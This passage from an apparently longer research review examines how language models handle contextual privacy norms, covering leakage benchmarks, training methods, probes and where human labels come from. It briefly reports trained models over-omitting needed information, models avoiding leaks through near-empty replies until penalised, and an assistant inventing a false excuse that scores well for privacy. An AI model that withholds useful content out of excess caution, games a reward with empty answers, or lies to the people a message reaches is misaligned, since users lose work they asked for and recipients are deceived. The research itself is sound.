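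The two right-hand results for Nemotron have almost the same leakage rate, but the model trained with the reward model omitted useful information far more often. A test that measured only leakage would not have shown this difference. The keyword reward also increased omissions in all three models here, so part of its effect on leakage seems to come from caution, at least outside the kind of task it was designed for.

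Models seem to learn caution most easily. Tamber and colleagues had to penalise very short replies to stop the models from avoiding leaks by saying almost nothing. Even with human comments, the two Qwen models omitted somewhat more than before training, though this increase was much smaller than the fall in leaks. Only Nemotron reduced both leaks and omissions.

In one scenario, an aid worker asks for an email to a logistics officer listing families who need extra rations. Claude Opus 4.7 included the children's malnutrition measurements. The trained Nemotron left out the medical notes and sent only the names, family sizes and registration numbers that the worker had asked for. Software that masks personal data would also have removed the names and numbers, making the email useless.

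Nemotron also improved on tests it had not trained on. On *CIMemories*, where the same fact can be necessary in one task and improper in another, its violation rate fell from 33.4% to 25.4%, and the share of necessary facts it included rose from 32.6% to 35.6%. On PrivacyLens, its leakage fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, and its replies became slightly more helpful. The two Qwen models improved on all four measures, although their PrivacyLens leakage fell by only about two points. The gains are modest, and GPT-5.5 supplied the *CIMemories* labels. But a model that had only become more cautious would have included fewer of the necessary facts.

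### Drawing out a norm or teaching one

A model that discriminates better after training may have learned the norm during training or had it beforehand. Prompting provides some evidence about which, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Tamber and colleagues added one instruction to consider the relationship between sender and recipient before disclosing anything. GPT-5.5's leakage rate fell from 23.3% to 14.5%, and its omissions also fell slightly, from 18.3% to 17.5%. The instruction didn't mention rations, diagnoses or bank accounts, so GPT-5.5 must have supplied the specific norms itself. This is good evidence that it already had some knowledge of them but wasn't fully using it.

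The same instruction barely changed Qwen3-4B's leakage (62.9% instead of 63.0%), whereas training with human comments reduced it to 40.8%. Training may have taught Qwen norms it lacked, or it may work better than instruction at getting a small model to apply norms it already has. The second explanation is plausible for Lan and colleagues' models too, because 590 tasks are few for learning the norms of ten domains, including health care, finance and education. But those tasks also contain GPT-4's opinions about what is appropriate, and a model could learn a general rule from them, such as leaving out whatever the task doesn't need.

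In *Reinforcing privacy reasoning in LLMs via normative simulacra from fiction*, Franchi, Choksi, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier fine-tuning for using narrow, task-specific data, and draw norms from fiction instead. Training on broader data would make it harder for a model to succeed with a rule that works only for one kind of task, but it would not show whether the model already had the norms.

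One test would be to train two copies of a model on the same number of examples, one with real norms and one with reversed norms. The tasks and the information they need would stay the same, and only the people entitled to that information would change. In the refund case, for instance, under the reversed norm, the fellow student could have the account number and the billing office could not. If the model had no prior norm about recipients, it should learn both versions equally fast. If it learned the real version from far fewer examples and applied it to new pairs of recipient and information, training would probably be drawing on something the model already represented.

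## Which human norms can a model's representation be checked against?

Training a model on reversed norms makes sense only if someone knows which norms are the real ones. Probes for violations require the same knowledge, because they learn from labels that someone has to supply. The refund case is easy to label, since hardly anyone thinks a fellow student should have the account number. Many other flows are harder to label, and researchers have taken their labels from surveys, statutes, other language models and templates they wrote themselves.

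Poor agreement with a set of labels can mean that a model has no norm or that it has a different one. Suppose a model treats employers, but not journalists, as entitled to hear about an employee's illness. Its verdicts depend on who receives what, so they fit the norm hypothesis, yet it would be marked wrong about employers if the labels barred both recipients. The surface and norm hypotheses differ over what a model's signal depends on, not over whether its norms are good.

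### Four kinds of label

Researchers who write templates decide the labels as they write. Wang and colleagues wrote the dinner-party conversation in their matched pairs to be a violation, and few people would disagree. Their scenarios about Jordan's chronic condition would be harder to label. They include the sentence "Jordan has given explicit permission to share this information", but don't specify with whom. A reader who thinks the permission covers anyone would allow the journalist to be told about the condition, while a reader who thinks it covers only Jordan's care would not. A probe trained on labels for these scenarios would learn the researchers' own reading of the permission.

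Survey labels, such as the human ratings in ConfAIde, are averages of what people say they expect. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a fuller survey about what may be done with the things people tell a chatbot. The survey varies all five parameters, with particular emphasis on the transmission principle.

Statutory labels record what one law allows. PrivaCI-Bench, for instance, can label a hospital's disclosure as permitted by HIPAA, prohibited by it, or outside its scope.

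The fourth source is another model. Wang and colleagues measured leakage in role-plays and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their instructions define a violation as a flow that breaches established contextual norms, so the label depends partly on which norms GPT-4o-mini applies. If the judge and the tested model learned from similar text, they may agree for that reason, whether or not people would agree with them. The circularity is greater in *CIMemories*, where GPT-5 wrote the labels and was one of the models tested.

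### What ratings of "sensitive" data leave out

Some surveys ask how sensitive different types of data are without giving any context. In a Pew Research Center survey, Americans rated Social Security numbers the most sensitive, and media tastes and purchasing habits among the least. These ratings look like evidence that people themselves judge privacy by the type of data.

They may only show what respondents had in mind. Someone who has to rate "health information" probably imagines a recipient. If g(r, t) is how objectionable the person finds it that recipient r gets information t, and π(r | t) is the chance that the person is thinking of r, the average rating is

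f(t) = Σ π(r | t) g(r, t), summed over recipients

The result depends only on t, as does the function that defines the surface hypothesis, even though the person's views also depend on the recipient. Suppose two people both score health information at 0 when a doctor receives it and at 100 when an employer does. If one thinks of each recipient half the time and answers 50, while the other thinks only of employers and answers 100, they appear to disagree even though they share a norm. Similarly, Social Security numbers may rank first because people picture a thief receiving them, and purchases may rank low because people picture a shop.

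In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) tested whether such ratings hold once the context is fixed. They asked 569 people to rate short scenarios that systematically varied who received the information and what they used it for. How well the use of "sensitive" information met people's expectations depended heavily on both.

They also re-examined survey researcher Alan Westin's well-known division of the public into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. These categories mattered little compared with who received the data and how it was used. On average, even the "unconcerned" rated the scenarios as failing to meet their expectations, and people in all the categories had similar ideas of what a violation is.

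When people rate data types without context, their ratings average over unstated recipients. A probe fitted to those ratings would therefore find a data-type signal even in a model that followed norms perfectly. For the same reason, ConfAIde's first tier is its least informative, although GPT-4 and ChatGPT agreed with people most closely there. Agreement on that tier shows only that the models reproduce people's averages.

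### Privacy bias

A researcher can also start from the model's own answers and compare them with human ones afterwards. In *LLM-CI*, Shvartzshnaider, Duddu and Lacalamita (2024) set out to assess the norms that models encode, and warned that these could vary with the model, its training data and its optimisation, and that small changes in a prompt could change the answers. In *Privacy Bias in Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2026) instead call what they measure "privacy bias", defined as the appropriateness that a model's responses assign to an information flow. The new name is more accurate, because the appropriateness a model assigns to a flow isn't a norm of any society.

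Shvartzshnaider and Duddu describe their procedure in an earlier version of the study. They gave models 6,912 vignettes about connected devices, such as a fitness tracker that sends its owner's data to some recipient under some condition. The model chose one of five answers, from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable. For most models, they presented each vignette in 11 wordings and the five answers in three orders, making 33 prompts per vignette. They set the temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) to zero, so differences between answers came from the prompts.

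Most models' answers varied considerably. Only GPT-4o-mini stayed fairly stable when the wording changed, and every model's answers varied somewhat when the order of the answer options changed. The researchers therefore kept a vignette only if at least 30 of the 33 prompts produced a valid answer and a majority of answers agreed. This filter is loose, since under a simple majority 17 identical answers out of 33 would be enough. It also removes the vignettes that a model answers least consistently, so the results may make the model look more consistent than it is.

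Expected values enter at the next step. If A is the appropriateness that the model assigns and T the expected value, the privacy bias delta is

Δ = E[D(A, T)]

where D measures the distance between the two and E is the average over flows. T can come from norms, preferences or statutes, so a model has a different delta for each source of labels.

ConfAIde computes each vignette's delta as the model's mean answer minus the mean human rating. Most models deviated from people on many flows. Two had an average delta close to zero, which ConfAIde interprets as a sign of better alignment with expectations. But if the differences keep their signs, errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that is one point too permissive about half the flows and one point too strict about the rest has an average delta of zero, even though it is wrong about every flow. Averaging the absolute differences would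 prevent this.

Ratings also depend on the model. *Privacy Bias in Language Models*, by Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, reports that GPT-4o-mini rates flows for advertising or indefinite storage as somewhat to strongly acceptable, while Llama-3.1-8B rates them as somewhat unacceptable. Both models accept flows the owner has consented to. However, the earlier version of the paper reports that GPT-4o-mini rated advertising and indefinite storage as somewhat or strongly *un*acceptable. One description may contain an error, or a change in procedure may have reversed the result. Either way, a single set of privacy ratings is weak evidence about what a model represents.

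The distinction between A and Δ is still useful for probing. Researchers can train one probe on the model's own stable answers and another on people's ratings of the same flows. If the first works and the second fails, the model has formed verdicts that differ from people's. If both fail, the hidden states may contain no verdict, at least in a form the probe can read. Studies that use only human labels, or only researchers' labels, cannot distinguish these cases.

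### What the law can label

Statutes, unlike surveys, provide written rules with professional judgements about how they apply. Fan and colleagues built GoldCoin by treating each clause of the HIPAA privacy rule, together with the headings above it, as a norm. GPT-4 sorted the clauses by whether they permit a flow, forbid one or do neither, then wrote a story for each of the 309 clauses that permit or forbid one. Two experts agreed with the label in all but three stories, which is a high rate, but the researchers had already discarded stories that GPT-4 flagged as inconsistent with their clause.

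Fan and colleagues tested models on 107 US court cases to which HIPAA applied and an equal number to which it didn't. They asked the models whether the law applies and whether it permits the flow of information. Training on the invented stories improved on the other methods by 8% to 23% on the first question and 8% to 18% on the second. Training on the text of the law alone gave small and unstable gains, so the models seem to have needed examples of norms being applied.

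PrivaCI-Bench extends this to other laws, but its labels come from very different sources. Li and colleagues took 2,462 prohibited flows from GDPR enforcement cases. For the EU AI Act, which was too new to have cases, they used 3,000 combinations of answers to an official compliance questionnaire and had GPT-4o write a story for each. They also counted 675 company privacy policies as permitted flows, reasoning that companies write them carefully to meet regional standards.

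Even listing the norms in a statute takes interpretation. GoldCoin finds 309 permitting and forbidding norms in HIPAA, but the version that Li and colleagues reuse has 261. An uneven mix of verdicts can also make a model's accuracy misleading. Of the HIPAA court cases in PrivaCI-Bench where the law applies, 86 are permitted and 19 prohibited, so a model that always answered "permitted" would be right 82% of the time.

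A more basic problem is that legal and appropriate flows are different sets. Suppose one of the doctor's friends repeats the dinner-party story to the patient's employer. HIPAA binds health-care providers, insurers and the firms that handle records for them, but not dinner guests, so the correct legal label is "not applicable". The friend's disclosure still violates the norms of friendship and medicine. Merging "permitted" and "not applicable" into one class of acceptable flows would therefore train a probe to classify this gossip as acceptable. Some models also have trouble telling these two labels apart. On the AI Act cases, Mistral-7B recognised nearly all of those outside the law's scope but at most 8% of the permitted ones.

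Treating the flows in company policies as acceptable is even riskier, because a policy describes what a company intends to do, not what its customers expect. *Position*, the 2025 critique by Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, gives the example of photographing someone on a train, which can be legal but still violate the person's privacy.

Legal labels can test whether a model applies a stated rule to the parts of an information flow, but they are a poor test of whether it has learned the unwritten norms that govern most conversations.

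### The charge of misapplied theory

*Position* argues that studies of language models borrow the vocabulary of contextual integrity without its substance. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reduce the theory to four tenets and check nine works against them. The results for the four benchmarks that have come up here are:

| | ConfAIde | GoldCoin | PrivacyLens | CI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats privacy as appropriate flow | no | no | no | yes |
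| Judges flows by privacy norms | no | no | no | no |
| Specifies all five parameters | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Assesses whether the norms are legitimate | no | no | no | no |

None of the nine works satisfies the second or fourth tenet. On the second, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that they all substitute statutes, crowdsourced preferences or the researchers' own views for norms. In CI-Bench, some of the authors made the judgements themselves and acknowledged that these may not reflect norms. Preferences are an unreliable guide to norms because a norm can serve the public against the wishes of the people it affects, as when doctors must report certain diseases. Norms can also reflect, in Nissenbaum's words, "the oppressive victories of some interests over others", so the theory requires a separate assessment of their legitimacy.

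The objection to stand-ins also applies to the probes. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on templates, and GPT-4o supplied the labels for the texts that were based on Solove's taxonomy. A probe that matches such labels supports a claim about how the researchers or GPT-4o view privacy. Extending that claim to human norms requires further evidence, such as the transfer to ConfAIde's ratings.

Missing parameters are also a problem, because when a flow's sender or terms aren't stated, the judgment depends on what the reader assumes. The labels on the matched pairs follow whether the flow is appropriate, so the criticism of treating privacy as leakage of sensitive data doesn't apply to them.

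The legitimacy of a norm matters less here, because whether a model represents the norm is a descriptive question. A model that accurately represented an unjust norm would still be evidence for the norm hypothesis. Legitimacy becomes important when researchers steer or train a model towards a norm and describe the result as protecting privacy.

*Position* also criticises experimental practice. Some of the nine works average several answers to the same prompt, but none tests whether its results hold when the prompt is paraphrased or the options are reordered. Probe studies that use only one judgement template have the same weakness, and Noël's results suggest that it could be serious.

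Benchmark builders have a good reply, which comes partly from *Position*. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu write that the discrepancies don't make existing work obsolete, and that researchers may use the five-part description of a flow to study legal compliance or preferences if they say that is what they are studying. That change of wording would leave most of the benchmarks' numbers unchanged.

Benchmark builders could also argue that every test needs a stand-in, because nobody can observe a norm directly, and that a standard no dataset meets gives little guidance about which dataset is better. Martin and Nissenbaum themselves used a survey with a simplified set of parameters, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu used ConfAIde's crowdsourced averages as the expected values for their delta. Stand-ins are most trustworthy where they agree. The doctor's dinner-party story would probably count as a violation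 under statute, survey and template, and it is unlikely that all three are wrong for the same reason. But such clear cases tend to contain many cue words, so a model could easily pass a benchmark limited to them by word association.

### When people disagree

Checking a model against an average or majority vote assumes that there is one correct answer. In *PrivacyReasoner*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that yes-or-no judgements of invented scenarios leave out how people weigh trade-offs and draw on experience. They tried to predict what particular users of Hacker News, a technology forum, would say about privacy stories in the news. Their system summarises a user's past comments into a profile, selects the parts relevant to the new story and writes a comment as that user. GPT-4o then labels the real and the generated comment with any of 14 concerns, such as invasive monitoring or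 lack of informed consent.

The system's F1 score was 0.473. A model given no information about the user scored 0.335, one given only the user's privacy type, out of five, scored 0.403, and one that looked up similar past comments scored 0.449. So people's concerns differ in ways that their history partly predicts, and a broad type captures only some of the difference. But the scores are low, and the forum's users are hardly typical. A concern about a news story also isn't a judgment about whether an information flow is acceptable, since two people can object to the same practice for different reasons.

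This helps reconcile the study with Martin and Nissenbaum's finding that people share an idea of what a violation is. Some disagreement disappears once the context is fixed, as with the two people who imagined different recipients for health information. Some of the disagreement in RedactionBench may also disappear this way. Disagreement that remains after a survey states the whole flow is better evidence that people hold different norms.

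Disclosure can also be partial, which a yes-or-no label cannot record. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who wants a day off for a second-round job interview and asks an assistant to write to the manager. The assistant could name the interview, leave the reason out, give a vaguer reason such as a personal appointment, or invent one, such as a visit to the dentist. The researchers had a model read the conversation and guess each private fact. An exact guess scores 1, a guess in the right category scores 0.5, and anything else scores 0. The leakage score is the average over all the facts.

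With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, leakage was 0.40 with no protective strategy, 0.29 when the assistant gave a vaguer reason, 0.22 when it invented one and 0.16 when it left the reason out. Leakage also grew as the conversation continued. Across seven models, two follow-up questions raised the share of exact guesses by 11.8 percentage points for vague replies, 8.3 for omissions and 3.9 for inventions. A label on the first message would therefore understate what the manager eventually learns.

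The half point is a convention, not a measure of harm. An employer may treat someone just as badly after learning of "a health problem" as after learning the diagnosis. Lying to the manager also earns a good score, though it may breach a different norm. Even so, a graded label is closer to ordinary practice than a binary one. A researcher could fit a probe to it with linear instead of logistic regression, then check whether the signal for "a personal appointment" falls between the signals for silence and for the interview.

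### One framework for every use

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, argue that no single framework can protect what people type into chatbots. They reviewed 31 papers on the subject and found that more than three quarters proposed a method for all uses, while over half didn't discuss its limitations. All 11 public tools they examined were also meant for general use.

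They illustrate the problem with three invented users. Avery wants a marathon training plan and worries about targeted advertising. Sasha works with confidential company documents. Tao wants help with casual emails and would like to leave out unnecessary identifying details. Software that masks names and numbers suits Tao, but the rest of the text could still expose Avery to advertisers and reveal Sasha's company's plans. Encryption would protect Sasha's documents but costs too much for the other two. They argue that a tool that adapted to all three would require more knowledge of privacy than most users have.

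Ganesh and colleagues study what users reveal to the company that runs a model, not what the model passes on to others, so their argument bears on probes only indirectly. It is persuasive against a fixed list of private items, and it agrees with the conclusion in *NeuroFilter*, which shares an author, that each context needs its own probe. It is less persuasive against a system that takes the context as an input, since contextual integrity is a single framework whose verdicts vary with the recipient and the terms. Ganesh and colleagues briefly consider the reply that models could learn context, citing other work for the view that a contextual framework can't be a purely technical solution and also needs efforts beyond the software. Whether a model can learn context is also partly an empirical question, which probes with better labels could help to answer.

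### A better set of labels

Each vignette that raters label would need to state the five parameters and the purpose of the setting, so that raters don't have to imagine a recipient. Raters would also need answer options for missing facts and for cases that no norm covers, since a forced yes or no would record a false verdict either way.

Several people should rate each flow. If the public is evenly split, two raters will still agree half the time, and their agreement will look like a norm. Ten raters would all agree only about 0.2% of the time.

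The dataset should keep every rater's answer, because disagreement limits how well any probe can do. In the human judgements that Tamber and colleagues used to train models, two annotators agreed about a leak 78% of the time. If a share p of people call a given message a leak, two of them agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

and the best possible guess at one person's answer is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If every message divided people equally sharply, 78% agreement would correspond to p ≈ 0.87. If instead some messages divided people evenly and the rest not at all, the best guess would be right 78% of the time. The ceiling therefore lies between 78% and 87%. A probe that predicted individual annotators' answers with 95% accuracy would more likely have found a flaw in the dataset than a norm. Majority labels hide this ceiling, because a probe can score 100%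 on them even where the majority is 51%.

Finally, each community should have its own labels. Vitak and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of vignette survey to people in the United States and the Netherlands, which regulate consumer privacy very differently. If one community rated a flow at +80 and another at −80, the pooled label would be 0, which matches neither community's view. With separate labels, a researcher could train one probe on each community's ratings and test both on new pairs of recipient and information. If only the American probe worked, the model would represent American norms and not Dutch ones. If both worked, either set of norms could be recovered from the hidden states, and the researcher would still need to test which one the model follows when it writes a message.
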